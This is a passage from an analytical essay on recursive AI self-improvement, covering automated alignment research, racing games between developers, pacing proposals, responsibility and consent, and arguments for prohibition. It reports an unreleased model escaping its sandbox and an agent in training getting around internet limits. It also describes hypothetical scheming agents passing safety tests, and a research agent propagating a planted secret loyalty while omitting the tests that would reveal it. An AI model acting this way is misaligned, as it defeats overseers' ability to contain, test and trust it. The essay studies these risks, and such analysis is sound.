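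Anthropic then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production systems. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* a gain of half a point, which is within the noise. They made only one attempt and suspect they set up the test badly. But they also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

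A deeper limit of this experiment is that the agents made progress because a server holding the correct answers scored every attempt. When people supervise a system that knows more than they do, nobody has those answers. The hope is that methods found with known answers will also work without them, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They expect the main bottleneck in safety research to move from generating ideas to designing tests that agents can optimise for without overfitting. Anthropic also warns of an "alien science", in which people could no longer verify the ideas that AI systems produce.

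### Errors that survive review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue against relying on automated safety research. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents produces the evidence that the next one is safe. Setting deliberate sabotage aside, they argue that even agents with no hidden objective could produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong.

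Alignment research includes many tasks without a clear test of success, which Bowkis and colleagues call fuzzy. People can check whether a program runs, but it is much harder to judge whether an honesty test on a small model provides any evidence about a far more capable one. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, but in others human judgement is systematically flawed. Training on human approval then teaches an agent to avoid the mistakes people notice, leaving the ones they miss. An AI system may also make mistakes that no human colleague would. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested.

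Science often recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an aether, and later physicists abandoned the idea in light of new experiments and theory. AI safety research may not have time to recover, because a laboratory that trusts a mistaken assessment could deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

Even correct studies can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that the next agent is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, a flaw in that theory could undermine them all.

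Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that the chance of scheming is 20 per cent before anyone reads the papers. A safe agent always passes each paper's test, and a scheming one passes half the time. If the ten tests are independent, a scheming agent passes them all with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000, and the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 0.02 per cent. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent passes everything. It then passes all ten with probability

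$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101$$

and the chance of scheming after ten passes is about 2.5 per cent, a hundred times higher. A thousand more papers based on the same theory would barely reduce it. One paper that tested the theory itself would be worth more than all of them.

Human researchers also share assumptions, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with AI because copies of one model share weights and training data and can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. This is plausible, but they infer it from these mechanisms and do not measure how often the problem occurs.

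Some researchers see two ways to train agents for work that people cannot grade. One is to train them on similar tasks with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing better tests. But if people cannot judge the new tests, they cannot tell whether the skill carried over. The other is to break a hard judgement into easier parts, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until the disagreement comes down to a point that a person can settle. Some parts will still need judgement, and no existing method is good at recombining parts whose errors are correlated. Breaking up the task can still help as long as people judge the parts more reliably than the whole.

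### What partial help can do

The best reply is that safety research can be useful without being fully automated. Conitzer, who calls full automation of alignment research "a contradiction in terms", accepts that some automated help is better than none if recursive self-improvement goes ahead anyway. Imperfect AI reviewers should be compared with the human review that laboratories can provide, which is already limited.

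In the laboratory with 1,000 changes a day, human reviewers who read everything quickly miss about 36 of the 50 faults. Adding an AI reviewer that finds half of all faults would reduce that number. If the AI is as likely to find the faults people miss as the ones they catch, about 18 faults remain undetected. If it finds every fault the people find, which is the most the two can overlap, about 25 remain, so correlated errors reduce the benefit but do not eliminate it.

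Shared blind spots make it important that people keep reading the code. Suppose that ten of the 50 faults come from a blind spot that the AI reviewer shares with the agents that wrote the code. The AI reviewer would find none of these ten, however well it did on the rest. The human reviewers would catch about three of them even at their hurried pace, and none if they stopped reading.

Automated research could also free people for the work that most needs them. If an agent searches for ways to reduce sycophancy, a researcher has more time to ask whether the sycophancy test measures anything important. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods. This answers part of Bowkis and colleagues' objection, because it keeps agents on tasks with checkable results. A laboratory would still need a way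 to combine those results into a judgement about whether its next model is safe.

The benefit also depends on what the laboratory does with the time it saves. Suppose it responds to the AI reviewer by doubling its output to 2,000 changes a day, 100 of them faulty. Its ten people now have a tenth of the time they need to review each change properly, and they find about 15 faults. The AI reviewer finds half of the remaining 85, and about 43 get through. That is more than the 36 that got through each day before the laboratory had AI help with review.

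## How competition affects the decision to proceed

A laboratory could avoid that outcome by letting its output grow only as fast as its ability to check it. But a rival that did not wait would pull ahead, so each laboratory may press on even if all of them would prefer to slow down. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He stresses that this does not mean he thinks the field as a whole should greatly accelerate such research.

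Conitzer uses a small game to show that whether developers are caught in a trap, and what would get them out, depends on how much damage they expect and how it arises.

### If two starts do twice the damage

Two developers, A and B, each decide whether to start RSI. Starting brings a benefit of 1 to the developer that does it and nothing to the other. Each start also causes expected damage $r$ to both. Each cell of the table gives A's result, then B's.

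| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | $1-2r,\; 1-2r$ | $1-r,\; -r$ |
| A holds back | $-r,\; 1-r$ | $0,\; 0$ |

Starting changes A's result by $1-r$ whatever B does, so A gains by starting whenever $r$ is below 1. The same is true of B. If both start, each gets $1-2r$, which is negative once $r$ exceeds 1/2. There are therefore three cases: $r$ below 1/2, $r$ between 1/2 and 1, and $r$ above 1.

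- If $r$ is below 1/2, both start and both are better off. With $r = 1/4$, each gets 1/2.
- If $r$ is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With $r = 3/4$, both start and each loses 1/2, although both could have had 0 by holding back.
- If $r$ is above 1, starting harms even the developer that does it. With $r = 3/2$, a developer that starts alone loses 1/2, so it should hold back whatever its rival does.

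Most of the people Conitzer met at a recent AI safety event would put $r$ well above 3/2. If they were right and everyone knew it, nobody in this game would have a reason to start.

### If one start is as dangerous as two

Some dangers do not grow when more people take the same risk. Perhaps RSI always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If the house is flammable and one neighbour lights candles, it will burn down anyway, so the other may as well enjoy some too.

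If both developers start, each now gets $1-r$ instead of $1-2r$, and the rest of the table stays the same. Below $r = 1$, both start and both benefit, so there is no Prisoner's Dilemma. Above 1, both starting and both holding back are equilibria, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing only its own choice. With $r = 3/2$, each gets 0 if both hold back and loses 1/2 if both start. A developer that held back alone would lose 3/2, because it would suffer the damage without the benefit. This is a stag hunt, like the one Salib imagined among AI systems.

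Conitzer suggests that people could drift into the worse equilibrium, even though the obvious default is not to light candles. The neighbours may have lit small candles for years without harm, and may carry on out of habit when the shop has only large ones left.

He expects the real situation to fall between the two games. Suppose, then, that the second start adds a fraction $\lambda$ of the damage done by the first, so that each developer's loss from two starts is $(1+\lambda)r$.

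| | Both gain by starting | Prisoner's Dilemma | Two equilibria | Starting never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\lambda = 1$ (damages add) | $r$ below 1/2 | 1/2 to 1 | – | above 1 |
| $\lambda = 1/2$ | $r$ below 2/3 | 2/3 to 1 | 1 to 2 | above 2 |
| $\lambda = 0$ (one start is as dangerous as two) | $r$ below 1 | – | above 1 | – |

The value of $\lambda$ depends mainly on whether the two developers would fail for the same reason. If each start has an independent 10 per cent chance of causing the same disaster, the chance that at least one of them causes it is 19 per cent, and $\lambda$ is 0.9. If both developers rely on the same mistaken theory of alignment, $\lambda$ is close to 0.

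### Penalties or assurance

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a developer gains by breaking a promise to hold back, even if it is certain its rival will keep the same promise. The gain is $1-r$, or 1/4 when $r = 3/4$. An agreement therefore needs a penalty larger than this gain and someone able to impose it.

Where there are two equilibria, an agreement can hold without penalties, as long as each developer trusts the other enough. Take the flammable house, and let $q$ be the chance that the rival starts. Starting gives $1-r$ either way, while holding back gives $-qr$ on average, so holding back is better if

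$$q < 1 - \frac{1}{r}$$

With $r = 3/2$, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the chance of its rival starting is below one in three. With $r = 10$, it should hold back even if that chance is as high as 89 per cent. Convincing evidence of danger can therefore partly replace verification, because developers who expect more damage need less trust in each other to hold back.

### What the games leave out

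A company that is far behind may gain more from starting than the leader does. When damages add, a company with a benefit of 2 will start at values of $r$ up to 2, while a leader with a benefit of 1 will start only up to 1.

Falling behind can also be harmful in itself. Suppose a developer that holds back while its rival starts loses a further $c$, in customers or military advantage. When damages add, it should then start if its rival does whenever $r$ is below $1+c$. For $r$ between 1 and $1+c$, there are now two equilibria, one in which both developers start and one in which neither does, whereas without the loss $c$ neither would start.

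Developers also do not know $r$, so whether anyone starts depends on the most optimistic developer. Suppose that the true value is 1.2, that damages add, and that five developers estimate $r$ independently with a standard deviation of 0.3. Each has about a 25 per cent chance of estimating $r$ below 1 and starting, so the chance that at least one starts is about 77 per cent.

Finally, development proceeds in steps, and Conitzer acknowledges that a button to press is only a convenient abstraction. Steps can help if developers see each other's moves, because each can agree to hold back only as long as the other does. Take $r = 3/4$ at every step, with damages that add. Breaking the agreement gains 1/4 now but costs 1/2 at every later step, once the rival has started too. If a developer gives each step a weight $\delta$ relative to the one before, keeping the agreement pays when

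$$\frac{1}{4} \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\delta + \delta^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\delta}{2(1-\delta)}$$

which means that $\delta$ has to be at least 1/3. This fails if a single step gives a lead so large that the rival can no longer respond. Fast RSI would make that more likely, so it could weaken cooperation just when developers most need it.

### Experts who could not settle on conditions

In the games, $r$ is a number that somebody could estimate. An experience Conitzer describes suggests that people are far from being able to do so. In October 2026 he attended an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, where his working group had to specify the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet over two sessions. Their conditions ranged from fixing software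 vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced systems. One condition, which Conitzer doesn't think was a joke, was making sure that the resulting AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

He attributes the spread to people imagining different outcomes. The process might fizzle out, but if it took off, he distinguishes three levels.

1. AI becomes a much stronger version of what exists now. It hacks systems and proves theorems with ease, but affects the physical world only through existing connections.
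2. AI acts in the physical world by itself, for instance by running factories that build robots, and people can still follow its reasoning.
3. AI understands the world in ways that people cannot grasp. Asking them for feedback would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.

Better computer security is a sensible condition for someone who expects stronger hackers, but it would do little about AI that nobody can understand. Conitzer is not sure that anyone has thought much about which level is likely. Two developers who expect different levels could put $r$ at 1/4 and at 10, and so disagree about which game they are in before they negotiate.

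### The employees' letter and the pauses

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, because every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories, along with senior staff at Google DeepMind and Meta.

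John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In a stag hunt, signing helps because each company learns that influential people at its rivals also want to be able to slow down. But a signature is weak evidence of what a company would do. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, signed even though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful.

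Some companies then held back. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. At a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The same month, OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says this came at "a real competitive cost". A Turkish report from December, Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, found it unclear whether that pause had ended. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

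Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it can better detect misuse. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) earlier contrasted METR's finding that the pace of development had doubled with Amodei's calls to slow down.

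These pauses show that developers can hold back despite competition, but they are poor evidence that a developer will give up a real advantage for the common good. OpenAI's September pause followed a series of security failures, including one in which an agent in training got around limits on its internet access and reached a public chatbot. Continuing after such failures may harm a company more than it helps, so even a purely self-interested company might pause. Amodei denies that an incident caused Anthropic's delay, but the delay is partly meant to protect the new model's weights from theft, which also serves the company's own interest.

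### Slowing down together

In September, Amodei (2026) went beyond separate pauses in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and set out a three-step plan: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman agreed that pacing is needed and promised to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out.

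On 30 November Amodei added a speed limit under which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, a period that could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He wants Congress to consider requiring everyone to wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic recently finished about two models in eleven weeks, or one every 5.5 weeks. If each model had to wait for the one before it, a 14-day delay would lengthen that interval to about 7.5 weeks, and a 90-day delay would lengthen it to more than 18. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could keep working in the meantime. Anthropic asks everyone to wait longer than it waits on its own, as one would expect if it finds a long wait worthwhile only when its rivals wait too.

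In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons for still opposing a full pause: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it can be built safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. In thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and presumes that he would not. This is the right question, because a no would mean that Amodei thinks careful developers can make $r$ small enough for everyone to gain by proceeding, and that no amount of trust between rivals would persuade him to stop.

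He also thinks competition can reduce the danger. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that rivals who follow Anthropic's example will race to superintelligence as well as to better safety practices.

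### Checking that rivals hold back

OpenAI complains that it has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Amodei proposes to address this with embedded evaluators. Since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. Mowshowitz thinks companies have given less access than promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. That obstacle will be hard to remove, since the details that would prove a laboratory is holding back are often ones its rivals would like to copy.

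OpenAI's own proposal, also from 30 November, is that companies agree on successive thresholds of capability and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces it to an essay Pachocki published on 22 November. The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$ to the $N$ pieces of a text, its perplexity is

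$$\left(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N\right)^{-1/N}$$

and lower is better. Pachocki accepts that values are hard to compare between laboratories. One reason is that models divide text into different pieces. If two models both give a passage a total probability of $2^{-100}$, one that divides it into 50 pieces has a perplexity of $2^2 = 4$, and one that divides it into 25 has $2^4 = 16$. Companies could correct for this by scoring each character on an agreed text. That would not help with gains from reasoning at length before answering, which perplexity misses, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal includes no means of enforcement, which might be tolerable in a stag hunt but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

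### Governments as players

A law could supply the penalty, and Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies would need government support anyway because they are legally difficult. Two members of Congress, Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders, want to go further than Amodei. They have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. The new Democratic majority in Congress may improve the chances of some law, but President Trump could veto it. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Amodei's plan, reports that in September Trump dismissed pacing with the words "whoever wins AI, wins". It also reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told laboratories to police themselves without a cartel.

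An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker quotes Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 90-day wait delayed every generation by the full 90 days and Chinese developers did not slow down, two generations would use up a six-month lead. Amodei proposes keeping export controls on chips to give American companies time for precautions. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself.

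Trump's phrase implies a large $c$, the loss from letting a rival go ahead alone. If two governments both believed this loss was large, they could keep racing at levels of danger that would stop either of them if it had no rival. In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and Axios reported that the two countries had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence. A hotline can help a government respond to an incident, but it gives neither side evidence that the other is holding back. Without that evidence, a government that fears losing the race has little reason to slow down first.

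## Responsibility, consent and power

Most of the people who would be harmed in Conitzer's games are not players, because they don't run a laboratory or a government. Nobody has asked them whether developers should proceed. A choice that suits every developer could still wrong them, and if it ended badly, they might struggle to find anyone to hold responsible.

### Who answers for a harmful change

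*Should humans control autonomous AI?* (Mail & Guardian, 2026) observes that even the most sophisticated machines have so far relied on people to set their goals and answer for their actions. RSI makes it harder to say who should be held responsible. Suppose an agent at a laboratory rewrites the program that downloads training data, and the new version skips the certificate check. A second agent reviews the change and recommends it. An engineer with 200 changes to review that day approves it. Months later, an impostor exploits the missing check to insert false medical data into a successor's training set, and a hospital that relies on the successor gives patients the wrong doses.

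The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine's actions only if that person had control over it, which requires knowing roughly what it would do and being able to choose otherwise. The makers and operators of a machine that keeps learning may be unable to predict its behaviour even in principle, so blaming them would be unjust, and blaming the machine makes little sense. Matthias thought society could either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face cases where nobody can justly be held responsible.

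His argument fits some faults better than others. When a successor picks up a trait from lists of numbers, nobody could have predicted it by reading the data. But the skipped certificate check was in plain view, and a competent engineer would probably have caught it with twenty minutes to look. The engineer didn't have that time because someone had decided how many changes the agents could submit and how many people would check them. That person could foresee that faults would get through, though not which ones, and is to blame in the same way as an airline that halves its maintenance staff and then has a crash, even if it couldn't have known which part would fail.

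This narrows the gap but does not close it. Someone who knowingly runs a risk is responsible for running it, but may deserve less blame if it leads to a kind of disaster nobody had imagined. The law can make a company pay either way, as it often does with the owners of dangerous animals. The patients would then receive compensation, but might still not know whether anyone had wronged them.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to keep people responsible for what such systems do. They think people can control a system without steering each of its actions if the system meets two conditions.

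- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and recognises that others may rightly hold them responsible for the results.

The laboratory in the example fails both. Security was a reason against the change, but the two agents responded only to whether the program worked. The head of research may understand the agents well enough, but never saw the change. The engineer approved it without understanding it, so the approval put a name on the record but added almost no control.

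It may even have made things worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The engineer takes the blame, which protects the company that set the pace.

To meet the conditions, the laboratory would have to test for security, and someone who knows how many faults the reviewers miss would need the authority to slow the agents down. That person could then fairly be held responsible for not using that authority. But tracing responsibility to a person gets harder with each generation of agents, because the person needs understanding as well as authority, and someone who understood the first agent may have little idea what an agent designed by its descendants can do.

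### Imposing a risk on people who had no say

Blame is of little use if the harm is so large that nobody survives to assign it. The decision to take a risk that large at all needs to be justified.

Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, objects to the usual method of accepting a risk whenever the total expected benefits exceed the expected harms, because it allows one person to be put in danger for someone else's benefit. *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others. Applied strictly, this right would forbid driving, so Hansson allows an exception when the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers, for example, endanger each other but also benefit from being allowed to drive.

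RSI currently fits this exception poorly. A few company leaders make the decision, their investors and staff stand to gain the most, and everyone shares the danger. A farmer in Malawi can't start a laboratory of her own in return. She might gain from cheaper medicine, but nobody has guaranteed that any of the benefit will reach her. Nobody could compensate her if the process killed everyone.

However, delaying AI could also lead to deaths, because some of the about 60 million people who die each year might live if AI produced new treatments sooner. Suppose that AI would end all death from age and disease on the day it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to at most 60 million deaths, or 0.75 per cent of the about 8 billion people alive. If the delay lowered the chance of a disaster that kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would save more of the people now alive than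 would die because of it. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the threshold would be 0.075 points.

This calculation leaves out all the benefits of AI other than longer lives, and it ignores future generations, who would never be born if humanity went extinct. It also assumes that waiting makes the outcome safer, which may be false if nobody uses the time well or a more careless developer finishes first.

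The answer therefore depends heavily on how large the danger is. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks only for himself. A takeover might not kill everyone, but if it did, and if he is right about the odds, a year's delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only a fiftieth of the risk. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent would reach the opposite conclusion under the same generous assumption about cures, because no delay could remove the required 0.75 percentage points.

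An average also hides a conflict between people. Under the same assumption, an 85-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying within the year gains from skipping the delay as long as this adds less than about 10 percentage points to the risk. For a 30-year-old with a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, the limit is about 0.1 points. If the added risk falls between those limits, skipping the delay is good for the 85-year-old and bad for the 30-year-old. Hansson's condition would favour the 30-year-old, since it requires the risk to work to the advantage of each person exposed to it. This protects the young from a gamble taken for someone else's benefit, but the 85-year-old would have to give up her best chance.

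### What a vote could settle

Requiring everyone's consent would not help, because one refusal could block what billions of people wanted. Democracies usually settle such matters with decisions that bind even those who disagree. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) urges American voters and their representatives to take control from the AI companies immediately. OpenAI has accepted part of this argument, writing in September that whether and how to proceed with recursive self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on "informed democratic choices".

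Such a choice requires information, which is scarce when a company can redact most of the evidence about its own acceleration. It also requires the power to refuse. *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, by thezvi, quotes a summary of OpenAI's proposals. These would have CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not "approve or block deployments". Exame's *OpenAI pede que os EUA liderem um padrão global* (2026) reports that the international standards OpenAI proposed on 21 September would not be licences or require prior approval. Each country would decide whether to write them into law.

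OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested a stronger approach than the company takes now, with an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their deployment. The company still supports some limits. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), its head of global affairs, writes that Congress should pass mandatory rules and that governments should agree on when development must slow or stop. But it remains unclear who could make the company stop if it did not want to. Voters who can read an evaluation but can't act on it have not been asked for their consent.

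A binding American vote would still leave most people out, because Americans are only about 4 per cent of those at risk. This is a reason to want an international decision, though many of the governments involved do not represent their own people either.

### Power without cooperation

Voting also works only if officials, soldiers and staff respect the result. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs many people to help, and some will refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

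For example, suppose the leaders of an AI laboratory want to build a model that secretly serves them, and each person involved has a 2 per cent chance of exposing the plan. If the plan takes 200 people, the chance that nobody exposes it is $0.98^{200}$, or about 2 per cent. If AI does most of the work and five people are enough, the chance rises to $0.98^5$, or about 90 per cent. Real people are not independent, since one objector may encourage others and leaders can choose helpers they trust, but both effects also make a small group safer for the plotters.

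Employees have used this power recently. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti credits the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, with alerting lawmakers around the world. Coxon had said that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If agents did jobs like his, the company would have fewer employees who could resign, and it would lose little when one did.

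Pachocki has the same worry about his own industry. He warns of extreme concentration of power once "a few people operating a large computer" can do what used to take thousands of experts. This risk is especially high with an automated laboratory because it can also produce the next, better workforce, which its leaders may keep for themselves. Davidson and his co-authors worry about a small group having exclusive access to AI that excels at hacking, strategy or weapons design.

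One recommendation is that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as a conscientious officer would. This could work even better than relying on people, who may comply for fear of losing their jobs. But whoever controls the training can also remove the refusal, so the safeguard depends on people outside the leadership being able to inspect both the model and the process that made it.

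### Secret loyalties

Leaders who wanted an obedient AI workforce could create one covertly. A system has a secret loyalty if it appears to serve its users and its official owner but actually advances someone else's interests. A chief executive, a senior engineer or a foreign agent might plant such a loyalty.

RSI could preserve a secret loyalty across generations of models. Suppose an engineer trains a research agent to favour him, and the laboratory then uses this agent to write training data and tests for the next model. The agent could pass on the loyalty and leave out the tests that would reveal it. After a few generations, the engineer may have left the laboratory and the data he used may be gone. An army could then buy the latest model, see it behave well in every trial, and put it in charge of equipment, which the model would one day hand over to the engineer.

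There is no public evidence that this has happened. The experiments on subliminal learning and poisoned benchmarks showed parts of the route, but most of Roesner and Kohno's attempts to plant a backdoor failed. A secret loyalty also demands more of a model than skipping a certificate check, because the model has to recognise when it can help its master and behave normally the rest of the time. More capable models will probably be better at this, so the failures of weaker ones offer little reassurance.

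Provenance records and independent tests help against insiders as well as outside attackers, but someone who runs the laboratory may be able to switch them off, so the checks need to involve people whom no single leader can dismiss.

### Rival laboratories and open models

A coup is much harder when several groups have equally good AI. OpenAI gave this as a reason to keep competing, saying that competition gives people choice and "helps prevent a concentration of power". Open models, whose weights anyone can download, may spread power further. Lehane expects them to become nearly as capable as today's best models and widely available, and warns against regulation that entrenches the leading companies.

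How well rivals can keep each other in check depends on the gap in capability between them. If the AI available to a laboratory doubles in capability every $T$ months, it is $2^{6/T}$ times as capable as the AI of a rival six months behind. This is 1.4 times when $T$ is 12 months, 4 times when it is three months and 64 times when it is one month. Rivals that keep each other in check today might therefore stop doing so during a rapid acceleration, even if the lag between them stayed at six months. The same problem would apply to open models that reach today's frontier next year, and someone who downloads one still needs the chips to run it at scale.

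Competition also does little about secret loyalties, because laboratories do not let rivals inspect their models. Several companies could each have a model with a secret loyalty. Competition would not stop a head of state who can commandeer a laboratory's systems either, a danger that Davidson and his co-authors also consider.

Concern about concentrated power conflicts with the case for slowing down. One way to end a race between developers is to merge their projects, and in 2023 OpenAI mentioned a joint government project as one possibility. But whoever controlled that project would have no equal. Limits on several separate developers avoid this problem but are harder to enforce.

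### Harm to particular groups

A self-improving system can also treat people unequally without anyone intending it. Pu and colleagues warn that a system that explores as it learns may produce biased allocations, and that its successors may inherit the bias.

Suppose, for example, that a bank's system reviews each group of borrowers after a year and stops lending to any group that has repaid less than 85 per cent of its loans. Two groups each repay 90 per cent of their loans in the long run. The system made 500 loans to the larger group, so the chance that its repayment rate fell below 85 per cent by bad luck is far below one in a thousand. It made only 20 to the smaller group, for which the chance is about 13 per cent. If the system stops lending to the smaller group, it gets no further evidence about that group, so it never corrects the mistake. A successor trained on the bank's records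 would learn to treat the group as a bad risk.

A loop that selects by average score can make this worse. For example, a change might raise a system's score by 1 point for 96 per cent of people and lower it by 10 points for the other 4 per cent. The average rises by $0.96 \times 1 - 0.04 \times 10 = 0.56$ points, so the loop accepts the change. Five such updates raise the average by 2.8 points and lower the smaller group's score by 50 points.

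Developers could report a score for every group and reject changes that harm any of them, but they would need larger tests to do this well. In a test of 1,000 cases, only 40 would come from the smaller group. If the system passes half of those, its score for the group would have a random error of about 8 points, by the formula used earlier for selection errors, so a single drop of 10 points would be hard to tell from chance. Someone also has to decide which groups to measure, and is least likely to include people the designers never thought of. Pu and colleagues would require authorisation for any revision to a system's behavioural requirements, and an evaluation of how it affects such groups.

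### The case for prohibition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that no distribution of control would make superintelligence safe, because nobody would control it. They argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers grow AI systems without understanding them, so training for good behaviour doesn't reliably produce good goals. If a system became far more capable than people, it would pursue whatever goals it had, and would have little reason to leave people the resources they need. Developers could not learn from a first failure because everyone would be dead. They therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence, backed by monitoring AI chips.

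This conclusion depends on how likely alignment is to fail. Researchers have reduced several kinds of misbehaviour in current models, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view of training. But they could test those models and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that no one will get that chance with a system that can defeat its developers.

A statement published in October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. According to Miotti, its signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Someone can support the statement while thinking that alignment will probably succeed, because it requires those who want to proceed to make their case first. It is also closer to Hansson's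 view than a simple comparison of costs and benefits is.

Miotti himself rejects pacing because he thinks developing superintelligence more slowly leads to the same outcome. His reason, given in Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, is that no technical solution for controlling such systems is in sight. A bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September 2026 would ban superintelligence in the UK and commit the government to seeking an international ban.

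Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* replies that AI is more likely to save humanity than destroy it. A system that could design a deadly virus could also design a vaccine against it, and a ban might prevent both. This is a strong objection to banning all advanced AI, but Miotti's ban would still permit AI for science and defence. The objection therefore succeeds against Miotti's ban only if the vaccine requires a superintelligence or if nobody can draw a line between superintelligence and the permitted systems. Drawing that line is a serious difficulty for RSI, because a laboratory that keeps improving a permitted system might cross it without knowing. A limit set low enough to prevent this would also rule out some of the useful systems that Miotti wants to keep.

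### Proceeding under conditions

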